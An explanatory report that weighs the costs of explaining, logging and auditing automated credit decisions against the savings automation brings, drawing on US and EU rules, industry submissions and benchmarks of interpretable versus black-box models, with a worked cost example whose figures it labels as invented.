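# Does auditing and explaining automated decisions cancel the efficiency they were adopted for?

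## What automated decision systems save, and what explaining and auditing them involves

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people or to advise the staff who make them. Banks use it to grant or refuse credit, insurers to set premiums, public agencies to check benefit claims, and online platforms to remove posts. Organisations automate because a machine can handle a case faster, more cheaply or more accurately than an employee. The people affected, and regulators acting on their behalf, want to know why a decision was made and whether the system works properly. Answering them takes time and money, and many organisations say this would cancel the savings from automation. Whether they are right depends on how much automation saves and what explaining and auditing involve. A loan application illustrates both.

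### One application, from form to decision

Suppose a woman applies online to a bank for a car loan. She enters her income, her job and the amount she wants. The bank adds its own records and a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing histories. Newer systems use much more data. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes lenders using behavioural data, transactions and the digital traces people leave, which may help an applicant with no local credit history, such as a recent immigrant.

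The software then works through the application in stages. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules on consumer lending, and the official commentary in its *§ 1002.9 Notifications* describes the usual arrangements. Some facts, such as a bankruptcy or the applicant being a minor, trigger an automatic denial. If none turns up, a model converts the data into a score for how likely she is to repay, and the bank compares the score with its thresholds. If the thresholds were 600 and 660, for example, the bank might refuse everyone below 600 and approve everyone above 660. A loan officer would read and decide the applications in between, which fall into what the commentary calls a "gray band".

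The rules, the model and the thresholds together form a *decision system*, which is software that makes a decision about a person or case, or recommends one to staff. The bank is the *operator*, the organisation that uses the system and answers for its decisions, even if it buys the score from another company. A refusal is an *adverse decision*, meaning a decision against the person concerned.

An automated decision system may use an *interpretable model*, one whose full calculation a person can read. A points table, for example, adds points for years in the same job and subtracts points for each missed payment. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) gives the example of a decision tree, a branching series of questions in which anyone can trace the path from income and credit history to the result. A *black box* is a model too complex, or kept too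 secret, for anyone outside to follow its calculation. *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* (Loredan) illustrates complexity with deep neural networks, which combine enormous numbers of parameters in non-linear ways and may learn internal quantities that match no attribute people have a word for. Secrecy can make even a ten-line points table a black box to an applicant, if its owner won't show it to her.

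If the bank refuses the loan, it may owe the applicant an *explanation*, a statement of why the system reached that particular decision. Staff and auditors can also receive explanations. With a points table, the bank can read the reason directly from the table. With a black box, it has to compute a *post-hoc explanation* after the model has produced its output, using methods such as LIME or Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed. These estimates are approximations, and they vary in *faithfulness*, or how closely they reflect what the model used. Douglas thinks they are too unreliable to support an appeal and would limit fully automated decisions to interpretable models. The case for that limit depends on how faithful the methods are in practice and how much accuracy a lender loses by giving up the black box, both of which researchers can measure.

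Bauer and colleagues also distinguish a local explanation, which covers one person's score, from a global one, which describes how the model behaves on average across many cases. The applicant wants a local explanation, but a banking supervisor looking for signs of discrimination needs a global one, since they can learn little from one woman's letter.

The bank also keeps an *audit trail*, a record from which someone can later reconstruct the decision. It contains the inputs, the model version, the output, and anything staff did along the way. The model version matters because banks update their models, so the same application might score differently a year later. An *audit* is an examination of the system's records, behaviour or results against a stated standard. An auditor might rerun a sample of old applications to see whether they get the same scores, or compare the reasons in the refusal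 letters with the factors the model scored.

### What the operator gains

Douglas lists the aims of automating as accuracy, efficiency, consistency and objectivity. Accuracy and efficiency cover three gains that an operator can count: fewer errors, a lower cost per decision and a shorter wait. Douglas presents the four aims as goals and gives no measurements, so the list isn't evidence that any particular system has achieved them. An operator that claims one of the three gains needs to compare the system's results with those of its staff before automation.

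The cost per decision is everything the operator spends on deciding, divided by the number of decisions. Most of the saving comes from staff hours, so it depends heavily on how many applications loan officers still review. A bank that treats a wide range of applications as borderline may have automated fewer decisions than it assumes.

Waiting time runs from when the bank has a complete application to when the applicant hears back. It can change independently of cost. A bank can shorten its queue by hiring more loan officers, which raises the cost per decision, and an outside audit may be expensive without making anyone wait longer. A rule that a person must look at every refusal adds to both cost and waiting time.

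Bauer and colleagues describe the harm from two kinds of lending error. Overcautious lending shuts out people who would have repaid or charges them too much, while overoptimistic lending leaves borrowers with debts they can't sustain. The bank sees when a borrower defaults, but it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A claim of "fewer errors" can therefore leave out mistaken refusals, which are the errors that refused applicants care about.

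The accuracy gain is also the most disputed of the three. Bauer and colleagues hold that complex models often predict better and can distinguish risky borrowers from safe ones more accurately. Douglas, following Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, argues that predictions of "life outcomes" are unreliable, including whether someone will default on a car loan. He also cites welfare fraud detection in Amsterdam and food subsidies in the Indian state of Telangana as cases where automated systems went wrong. The two positions are partly compatible, because a score can be a poor guide to what one borrower will do and still beat loan officers on average over ten thousand borrowers, and the bank earns its money on the average. Douglas's point matters more to the individual who has to live with the decision.

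The *overhead* to set against these gains is the extra time, money or error that explaining, recording or auditing adds to a decision. Part of it is *fixed cost*, which the operator incurs once per system or per period, such as the work of building an explanation tool. The rest is *marginal cost*, which recurs with each decision, such as the minutes a loan officer spends writing reasons. A large lender can spread a fixed cost over many applications, but higher volume does much less to lower the marginal cost per application.

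### Explaining, recording and auditing are different tasks

Operators who complain about "transparency requirements" are often combining three tasks. These tasks have different recipients and timetables, and they rarely delay a decision.

| | Explaining | Recording | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the result | The applicant, or the loan officer with her file | Nobody, until a question comes up | Management, a regulator or an outside examiner |
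| When the work happens | After a refusal or on request; earlier if a loan officer relies on it | As the system decides | Before launch, or at intervals afterwards |
| What it covers | One decision | Every application, one by one | Many decisions together |
| Whether the decision waits | Only if a loan officer needs the explanation to decide | For as long as saving the record takes, at most | No, though a check before launch can delay the whole system |

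Under US lending rules, a lender can decide on an application in a second and explain a refusal weeks later, only to the few applicants who ask. According to the CFPB, the lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal notice can give the reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them, in which case she has 60 days to ask and the lender has another 30 to reply. Lenders don't have to give reasons for approvals, and sending the credit card counts as notification.

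When the explanation goes to staff, however, the applicant has to wait while someone reads it. Bauer and colleagues note that explanations can help a human decision-maker judge when to follow the model and when to overrule it. To use an explanation this way, the decision-maker has to read it before deciding.

Lenders have to record more cases than they have to explain. If an applicant withdraws, for example, the lender may not owe her a notice but must still keep the record. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications in a month, refuses 300, and gets 30 requests for reasons. It records all 1,000 cases but explains either 300 or 30, depending on which kind of notice it sends. An auditor might review the whole month at once, or none of it. An operator that multiplies the cost of one explanation by 1,000 therefore overstates its costs.

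The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also separates these tasks. It gives the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, one power to order explanations of a system, another to make a company retain data and documents, and a third to appoint outside auditors. These powers cover only systems the AI Office itself supervises, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model and those inside very large online platforms, so an ordinary bank's scoring model falls outside them.

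### What the law requires in October 2026

In the United States, the main duty to explain comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses credit must give, or offer, a statement of the specific principal reasons. Telling the applicant that she missed the qualifying score is not enough, but the statement can be very brief. The CFPB's current commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts "length of residence" as a reason, without requiring the lender to say how or why it counted against her, and advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This requirement of faithfulness applies to a black box as much as to a points table. Lenders commonly meet it with reason codes, short standard phrases that each stand for one factor.

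The CFPB withdrew its guidance on AI on 12 May 2025. The list in its *Withdrawn Guidance* includes two circulars on refusal notices, one about complex algorithms and one about sample forms. In the circular on sample forms, the CFPB had told lenders using AI not to tick a reason from the standard checklist if it wasn't the real reason, according to the text reproduced by Compliance Alliance. The two circulars were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* reports that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The withdrawal seems to make little practical difference, because the commentary still requires accurate reasons.

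A later change may matter more to auditors. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of them to the notice of reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results, whatever the lender intended. Auditors can therefore no longer take that standard from Regulation B. Lenders have a separate duty to keep records, and Consumer Compliance Outlook gives the period for consumer applications and refusal notices as 25 months.

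In the European Union, the duties already in force come mostly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Loredan reads "solely" to mean that no human was meaningfully involved, so Article 22 may not cover our applicant if her score fell in the gray band and a loan officer really considered her file. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, which is much more than the reason "length of residence" provides. It also held that a company cannot treat trade secrecy as an absolute bar to disclosure. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit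 Directive goes further for loans, requiring member states to guarantee borrowers human intervention and a comprehensible account of the assessment, including its logic and risks.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those used to assess credit. In the 2024 version, Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. Article 26 sets out the duties of the "deployer", which this report calls the operator, including telling people that the system is in use. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in it and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that staff make based on a system's output.

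Most of these requirements have been postponed. The 2026 Regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12 and 26. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment, as the National Law Review confirms, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under EU product safety law. In the preamble, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities, and warns that keeping the old date would have raised implementation costs significantly. Operators can fairly cite this as an official admission that compliance costs money. But the warning concerns the cost of complying before it is settled what compliance requires, and has little bearing on what an explanation or a log costs once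 the standards exist.

The high-risk rules also exempt operators of systems that are on the market or in service before the rules apply, unless the system's design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Lawyers could dispute whether a bank that retrains its scoring model every year has changed the design.

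Article 86 lies outside the postponed sections, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation formally exists already. But it applies to decisions that rest on a high-risk system, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a refused borrower seems unable to rely on Article 86, and the GDPR is probably the better basis for her request.

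## The operators' argument and how to test it with numbers

An operator can object to duties like these without defending secrecy. It can accept that people deserve reasons and that someone should check its systems, and still argue that the work would use up what it gained by automating. In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. Models that a person can read make more mistakes than the best black boxes.
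2. Explanations take time, because software has to compute them and staff have to write, check or read them.
3. Records and audits cost money, even if nobody ever questions a decision.
4. Disclosure helps people cheat, since an applicant who knows what the model rewards can adjust her application to suit.
5. Together these costs exceed what the operator saves by automating.

The costs are hard to avoid because reducing one often increases another. A bank that replaces its black box with a points table no longer needs post-hoc explanations, for example, but a points table is easier to copy and to game. But the bank could incur all four costs and still keep most of its saving. The argument succeeds only if the total is large enough compared with that saving, so the costs have to be added up.

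### What operators and their representatives say

In March 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, held three industry roundtables. One was for data scientists, one for chief data officers and other executives, and one for data protection officers, lawyers and consultants. According to their report, *Project explAIn* (2019), the executives thought compliance was achievable. They felt that some organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse, and that the real obstacle was more likely cost and resources.

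Participants also worried that detailed explanations would give away commercial secrets, expose other people's personal data or help people game the system. Some complained that their companies developed products too quickly for legal and compliance staff to have any input. A participant in the data scientists' session pointed out that if more people knew their rights, more would use them, and some organisations might not want the extra work.

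ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions* stated the claim about cost more firmly than the ICO had. It said companies cite reasons such as high costs "more often than not", but the ICO hadn't counted companies. Its staff had taken notes while a group of executives discussed what "some organisations" do.

The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank that promotes data-driven business, stated the accuracy premise bluntly in a February 2019 filing to the US Federal Trade Commission. It wrote that a mandate for explainability is "essentially a mandate to use less-effective AI". It cites a textbook's remark that the most powerful models are usually the least interpretable, and argues that a slight loss of accuracy in self-driving cars could be enormously dangerous. Neither point shows how many more bad loans a lender would make with a simpler model. The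 Center's example of cheating is web search, where site owners who knew what Google's ranking rewarded filled their pages with hidden content to rank higher.

The Center also objects to holding software to a stricter standard than people, since employers don't have to publish notes on every CV they reject. But it accepts a duty to explain wherever the law already requires one for human decisions, and it gives refused credit as an example. It also wants operators to verify their systems with measures such as error analysis and bias testing. The filing therefore gives a bank little support for refusing to explain or test its automated decisions on car loans.

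More recent statements from banks focus on paperwork and delay. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents US retail banks, answered a White House request for views on rules that hold back AI. It mainly criticized 2011 supervisory guidance on "model risk", under which banks document and validate their models and have an independent party review the validation. The association called the independent review "increasingly burdensome" as models multiply. It added that the requirements before launch can cause "unwarranted delays" even for the lowest-risk models, while nonbank competitors face less scrutiny. It gave no figures for the cost per model or the days of delay. It also described the guidance as an effective foundation and asked regulators to clarify it and ease the requirements for low-risk models.

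US regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) note that the new version leaves out generative AI and AI agents. Their July 2026 letter responds to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that issues recommendations to financial regulators. The consultation proposed "sound practices", which are not binding by themselves. The two groups warn that "inflexible, AI-specific checklists and documentation requirements would slow adoption", and they oppose any duty to explain that applies just because a bank uses AI.

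According to the same letter, banks already expect more explanation for credit decisions than for office productivity tools, and they keep separate materials for technical staff, managers and customers. If so, not all of that work is a new cost of regulation. Trade associations have an interest in lighter rules, though their members know their own costs best. Their letters are better evidence of which costs operators object to than of how large those costs are.

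### Whether a reliable system needs explaining

Some philosophers argue that a sufficiently reliable system can do without explanations, which would make it hard to justify spending much on them. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out their case before answering it. The best-known version, by Alex John London in 2019, concerns medicine, where doctors often can't explain why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because it worked. A less accurate diagnostic system leaves some patients undiagnosed and sends others for tests they don't need. London concludes that accuracy should come before explanation where people understand the underlying causes poorly.

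Others have extended the case. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors may trust a system's results if a reliable process produced them, but that a good test score isn't enough to show reliability. A program that rated criminality from photographs of faces would fail their standard however well it scored, because experts know that facial structure doesn't indicate criminality. Krishnan responds to the worry that a black box might hide discrimination. She argues that an operator can find bias by comparing outcomes across groups, without explaining any single decision.

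None of this helps an operator that wants to avoid audits. A bank has to keep records and test results to show that its black box is reliable, or that its refusals don't fall unfairly on one group. Overall reliability also does little for an applicant who was refused a loan because somebody mistyped her income. She needs to know that income was the reason before she can spot the mistake.

In his reply, Buijsman accepts that outcomes are what count, but points out that in high-stakes work a person usually decides how to use the software's output, so an accurate system can still lead to poor decisions. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 percent of the time without help and 53.9 percent of the time with advice from an AI that was 86 percent accurate. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept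 their own answer 72 percent of the time. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 candidates. Recruiters with an 85 percent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 percent accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort when the advice was better.

These results undermine the assumption that a more accurate model improves decisions by the same amount. They are weaker evidence that explanations would help, since neither comparison tests that. An operator could even conclude from the hotel reviews that the person should perhaps be removed, because participants who accepted every piece of advice would have scored 86 percent. Buijsman answers that the person will stay because laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems.

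He also concedes that current explanations usually fall short of what staff need. He would therefore keep opaque systems in a supporting role and have staff decide on grounds they can state themselves, which takes more staff time. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, however, argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether a decision needs explaining depends on the decision and the harm it could do, regardless of who or what made it. Requiring every AI system to be explicable would therefore sacrifice performance on low-risk tasks for no benefit. But Robbins thinks a refused loan does need a reason, and he would keep machine learning out of such decisions entirely. He says an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations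 are acceptable, and that person could write the rules by hand. That doesn't seem to follow, because a bank may know that income and missed payments are acceptable grounds without knowing how much weight each deserves, and it uses machine learning to find the weights.

### An earlier list of costs

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, broke the cost of explanations into seven categories:

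- designing the explanation function, which may have to differ from one application or country to the next
- lost accuracy, when an operator picks a weaker model because it can explain it
- creating and storing logs of decisions
- giving away trade secrets
- conflict with security and other policies, as when criminals learn how to get past a fraud detector
- less freedom in later decisions, because an organisation that gives a reason once commits itself to applying it again
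- slower innovation, if explanation requirements delay a product's launch

They hold that the law should require an explanation only when its social benefits exceed its social costs, and they suggest scoring costs as low, medium or high when nobody can put a figure on them. They borrow Doshi-Velez and colleagues' example of a company that might never build a smart toaster if it had to make the toaster explain why the bread was ready. At the other extreme, an investigation into a serious accident can justify a very detailed explanation.

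Their most serious example of lost accuracy is money laundering. They cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1 to 2 percent of world GDP and that authorities seize less than 1 percent of them. A finance industry body had named explainability as one reason banks weren't adopting better detection systems. If that is right, even a slightly weaker model could lead to large losses, although most would fall on the public rather than the bank.

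The list is useful for finding costs, but it isn't enough to determine whether they exceed the saving. For instance, Beaudouin and colleagues call logging "very costly" and compare it with the connection records that some countries make telephone companies keep, but they don't give a cost per decision.

### The formula

To compare the overhead with the saving, an operator has to express both as an amount per decision:

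Net saving per decision = (manual cost − automated cost) − (F/N + l + a·e + r·t·w + d·L)

The first bracket is the gross saving from automation. The second is the overhead, and its terms are as follows.

- **F/N** is the yearly fixed cost F, such as audit fees and explanation software, divided by N, the number of decisions the system makes in a year.
- **l** is the cost of logging one decision.
- **a·e** is the share of decisions that the operator explains, times the cost of one explanation.
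- **r·t·w** is the share of decisions that staff review, times the hours each review takes, times the hourly wage.
- **d·L** is the added error rate, times the average loss from one error.

Most of the seven categories fit a term in the formula. Design work belongs in F and logs in l. Lost accuracy belongs in d·L, and so does successful cheating, since lending to a cheat is also a wrong decision. Trade secrets, the binding effect of reasons and slower launches have no term of their own. The formula also includes staff review, which Beaudouin and colleagues don't list separately.

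An operator can easily overstate its overhead when filling in the numbers. A US lender already had to give reasons for refusals when loan officers made every decision, so the manual cost should include the time they spent doing it. Leaving that time out makes an old cost look like one that automation added. Loan officers would also read gray-band applications without any rule on oversight, so their time belongs in the automated cost, and r should cover only the extra reviews that such a rule requires.

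A bank also overstates its costs if it counts both lost accuracy and the cost of explanations in full. It loses accuracy mostly when it uses a points table, and pays for explanations mostly when it uses a black-box model instead.

New laws can change the inputs. According to the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers, Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators to make disclosures after adverse outcomes and gives people a right to request human review. The law could raise both a and r, by an amount that depends on how many people request review.

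### An invented example

Suppose a lender makes one million decisions a year. A manual decision costs $20 and an automated one $0.50, so the gross saving is $19.50 per decision. All these figures are invented.

| Term | Invented values | Overhead per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost, F/N | $500,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | $0.50 |
| Logging, l | $0.001 | $0.001 |
| Explanations, a·e | 30% × $0.05 | $0.015 |
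| Staff review, r·t·w | 2% × 0.5 hours × $40 | $0.40 |
| Added errors, d·L | 0.1 percentage point × $5,000 | $5.00 |
| Total | | about $5.92 |

The overhead takes about 30 percent of the saving and leaves the lender $13.58 per decision. Added errors make up 85 percent of the overhead. The rest, including audits, logs, explanations and staff, comes to $0.92 per decision, or less than 5 percent of the saving.

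Changing one input at a time shows which changes would cause problems for the lender. In this example, the lender refuses 30 percent of applications and explains every refusal.

| Change to the example | Overhead | Left of the $19.50 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $5.92 | $13.58 |
| Explain every decision | $5.95 | $13.55 |
| No added errors | $0.92 | $18.58 |
| Added errors of 0.4 percentage points | $20.92 | −$1.42 |
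| Staff review every refusal | $11.52 | $7.98 |
| Staff review every decision | $25.52 | −$6.02 |
| 100,000 decisions a year | $10.42 | $9.08 |
| 20,000 decisions a year | $30.42 | −$10.92 |

Explaining every decision adds less than four cents per decision. Even if logging cost a hundred times as much, it would add only about ten cents. With these inputs, neither explanations nor storage cancels an operator's savings. Explanations would matter more if staff wrote each one by hand. At $5 each, explaining 30 percent of decisions would cost an average of $1.50 across all decisions.

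An added error rate of about 0.37 percentage points, however, is enough to cancel the whole saving, so the size of the accuracy gap is crucial. People who debate the trade-off often assume a large gap. Before its roundtables, for example, the ICO helped to run two citizens' juries, in which 36 members of the public chose between a system that was 75 percent accurate and fully explained, one that was 85 percent accurate and partly explained, and one that was 95 percent accurate with no explanation. Most jurors preferred the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys, but they tended to choose one with explanations for recruitment and criminal justice.

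The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledge that the design forced a choice that some experts, including some roundtable participants, consider false. If our lender lost ten percentage points of accuracy, the errors would cost it $500 per decision, about 25 times what it saves. If it lost a tenth of a point, they would cost $5. Only measurements of real models can show which figure is closer. If explanations and audits catch mistakes that would otherwise get through, the added error rate can also be negative, and d·L becomes a gain.

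Staff review is the other cost that can cancel the saving by itself. A half-hour review at $40 an hour costs $20, more than the lender saves on the case, so the lender loses money on every application that a person reviews in full. With the other inputs unchanged, it still saves money overall until staff review about 70 percent of decisions.

The number of decisions matters because F is a fixed cost. The other four terms add up to $5.416 per decision, which leaves $14.084 of each decision's saving to cover F. The lender therefore breaks even at $500,000 ÷ $14.084, or about 35,500 decisions a year, and below that the overhead exceeds the saving. Even with no added errors, the lender would need about 26,200 decisions a year to break even.

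Fixed costs may be a problem for large banks as well as small lenders, because N counts the decisions of one system. A large bank can run many models that each make few decisions, and if every model needs its own documentation and independent review, some could fall below the break-even point. This may explain why the Consumer Bankers Association complains about fixed costs even though 83 percent of its members hold more than $10 billion in assets. It supports the association's request for lighter treatment of low-risk models, but not of a scoring model that handles a million loan applications.

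The formula leaves out delay before launch, the bankers' other main complaint, which can cost more than several of the terms it includes. If validation held up the invented system for three months, the lender would miss the net saving on 250,000 decisions, or about $3.4 million. Spread over five years of use, that is about $0.68 per decision, more than the fixed cost or the staff review. The loss counts only if validation caused the delay, and only for the time beyond the testing the lender would have done anyway.

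## Accuracy lost by using a model that people can read

The invented lender in the last section lost its whole saving once its model's error rate rose by about 0.37 percentage points. Whether a real lender would lose that much accuracy by using an interpretable model depends mostly on what the model has to leave out to stay readable.

### How interpretable models reach a score

Suppose a points table starts everyone at 600. The car-loan applicant gains 10 points for each of her three years in the same job and 40 for an income that is high relative to the repayments. She loses 30 for each of two missed payments. Her score is 600 + 30 + 40 − 60 = 610, which puts her in the bank's gray band between 600 and 660. She can check the sum herself and see that she would have scored 640 with one fewer missed payment.

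In a small decision tree, each path through the questions ends in an estimate, for example that 12 percent of past borrowers who gave the same answers defaulted. A tree with three layers of yes-or-no questions has at most eight endpoints, so it can give no more than eight different estimates across all the bank's applicants.

An additive model works like a points table but replaces the fixed points with a curve for each variable:

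score = a + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years in job) + …

Here a is the starting value, and each f is a curve that a person can inspect on a graph. The income curve might rise steeply and then flatten, because an extra $10,000 is more informative about someone earning $20,000 than about someone earning $200,000.

In this basic form, a missed payment lowers the score by the same number of points whatever else is in the file. This makes the score easy to follow, but it can also make it wrong when variables *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose a high card balance is a bad sign only for people with an irregular income rather than a steady one. The table gives invented default rates for four groups of equal size and the closest fit an additive model can achieve.

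| Group | Actual default rate | Additive model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income, low balance | 4% | 2% |
| Steady income, high balance | 4% | 6% |
| Irregular income, low balance | 6% | 8% |
| Irregular income, high balance | 14% | 12% |

The additive model has to add the same four points for a high balance in both income groups, although the real difference is zero points in one group and eight in the other. If the lender refuses everyone with an estimate above 7 percent, it wrongly turns away the quarter of applicants with irregular incomes and low balances.

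A tree with two questions would get all four groups right, as would a points table with an extra line for people who have both an irregular income and a high balance. Interpretable models can therefore include interactions, but more than a few make them hard to read, and someone has to find the right ones. Black boxes such as boosted trees find interactions among hundreds of variables automatically. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

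### Two theories about the size of the loss

Some researchers expect accuracy to fall as models become easier to understand, while others consider this trade-off uncommon in practice, according to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025).

The computer scientists Cynthia Rudin and Lesia Semenova argue that many different models are often almost equally accurate on the same data, and that when this happens, one of them is often simple. This is easiest to see where outcomes are hard to predict, as in lending. People default because they lose a job or fall ill, and their loan application doesn't show that this will happen. A complex model can't predict it any better than a simple one, so many models end up about equally accurate. Lenders therefore have good reason to look for a simple model, but there is no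 guarantee that their own data will allow one that is as accurate.

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan argued in 2019 that simple rules can be improved in both efficiency and equity. The invented table shows how this could happen. Suppose people in a disadvantaged group more often have irregular incomes. Wrongly refusing people with irregular incomes and low balances then mainly affects that group. A rule that accounts for how these two factors interact gives the lender more good customers and narrows the gap in approvals. But a lender might not choose that rule, because the most profitable complex model might widen the gap.

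These arguments can both be right, because an improvement can be real but too small to matter. Researchers have to train both kinds of model on the same data to measure the improvement.

### What the benchmarks measured

Researchers often compare models by *AUC* ("area under the curve"). The curve plots the share of good cases a model would accept against the share of bad cases it would accept, at every possible threshold. In lending, AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who repaid a better score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

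*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compared four kinds of black box with simpler models on 13 public datasets. Eight of the datasets require a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether an email is spam or a patient has diabetes. On those eight, the black boxes averaged an AUC of 0.917, an additive model with smooth curves 0.900, and a linear model, which allows only straight lines, 0.883. Given 1,000 pairs of one "yes" case and one "no" case, the black boxes would rank 917 correctly and the additive model 900. Replacing straight lines with curves closed half of the gap, and Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest to interactions between variables.

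The result may not carry over to lending. The eight datasets have between 270 and 5,404 rows each, and none concerns loans. Selbæk and Hammer removed a credit dataset because most of its columns take only two values, and a curve through two points is no better than a straight line. The 0.917 figure is also an average over four black-box models. An operator would use whichever did best on its own data, so it could lose more accuracy by switching to an additive model.

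Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran a much bigger benchmark, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, that covers only interpretable models. They tested sixteen methods on 216 datasets, in more than 700,000 training runs. On the 137 datasets that call for predicting an amount, the same methods tended to do best, notably a type of additive model called an explainable boosting machine. On the 79 that call for choosing between two categories, such as "will default" and "will repay", they found no stable ranking. A dataset's characteristics didn't help to predict which method would do best on it, so a lender has to try several.

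The benchmark's sixteen methods include no black box, so it can't show how much accuracy a lender would give up by using a readable model. But Billa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of additive models, by Kruschel and colleagues, as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability. Their own main finding on training time is what they call an "interpretability tax". Methods that try to keep a model small take significantly longer to train, because the software has to search for a short list of variables or a small set of branches that still predicts well.

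This extra cost is unlikely to worry a large operator, which pays for training once per model version. An extra 100 hours of searching on a computer that rents for $5 an hour would cost $500, or 0.05 cents per decision over a million decisions.

Another approach keeps most of the black box and makes only its last step readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) starts with a model already trained on many tables, which can make predictions for a new table without further training. The modified version, KernelICL, replaces the final calculation with a weighted average of past outcomes. If the three past borrowers most similar to an applicant have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two repaid, her estimated chance of repaying is 0.8. Miftachov and colleagues report that KernelICL performed on par with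 existing models of the same type on 55 benchmark datasets.

A lender could use only part of this transparency, even though it seems to involve no loss of accuracy. The lender could show a loan officer which past cases counted and by how much. But KernelICL remains a black box because a neural network computes the similarity between cases from 512 internal quantities, so the lender couldn't show why the model treats those cases as similar. "You resemble these borrowers" isn't the kind of specific reason that Regulation B requires, and naming the borrowers would disclose their data. The average may also draw on too many cases for anyone to review, though Miftachov and colleagues describe a setting that reduces the number of cases with some loss of accuracy.

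### What lending data show, and what the gap could cost

The most relevant comparison comes from *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021). It uses about 300,000 US credit bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012, about 15 percent of whom defaulted within 24 months. Each file yielded 518 variables. Blattner and colleagues trained models on 80 percent of the files, more than 200,000 borrowers, and tested them on the rest.

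With all 518 variables, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.867 and a logistic model, which adds up one term per variable, had 0.863. A plain neural network, which is a black box like the boosted trees, did worse than both, at 0.850. Models of very different complexity thus had similar accuracy, as Rudin and Semenova's argument would suggest.

The loss was much larger when Blattner and colleagues cut the list to five variables. They measured it by squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Boosted trees had an error of 0.0934, a linear model with all the variables 0.0959, and a linear model with five variables 0.1103. About 15 percent of the total increase came from switching to a linear formula, and the rest came from dropping variables.

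Much of the accuracy therefore came from using many variables. Six of the ten variables that mattered most for predicting default record that the file lacks something, such as any date for a debt sent to collectors. General benchmarks can miss this kind of information. Billa and colleagues, for example, deleted every row with a missing value.

A formula with 518 terms may be readable enough for a refusal letter, because the lender can calculate each term's exact contribution and report the few that counted most against the applicant. An auditor can check the sum in the same way. An applicant who wants to work out her own score needs a short formula, so whether a lender must give up much accuracy depends on who has to read the model.

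AUC averages a model's performance over all approval thresholds, so a lender that wants to convert a difference in AUC into money needs to know how the models perform at the threshold it uses. A rough conversion assumes that the scores of repayers and defaulters follow bell curves of equal width, and that the lender approves 90 percent of the applicants who would repay. The lender would then also approve 24.9 percent of the applicants who would default if the AUC is 0.917, and 29.8 percent if it is 0.900, a difference of about five percentage points. The added cost per application is that difference, times the share of applicants who would default, times the loss on a bad loan.

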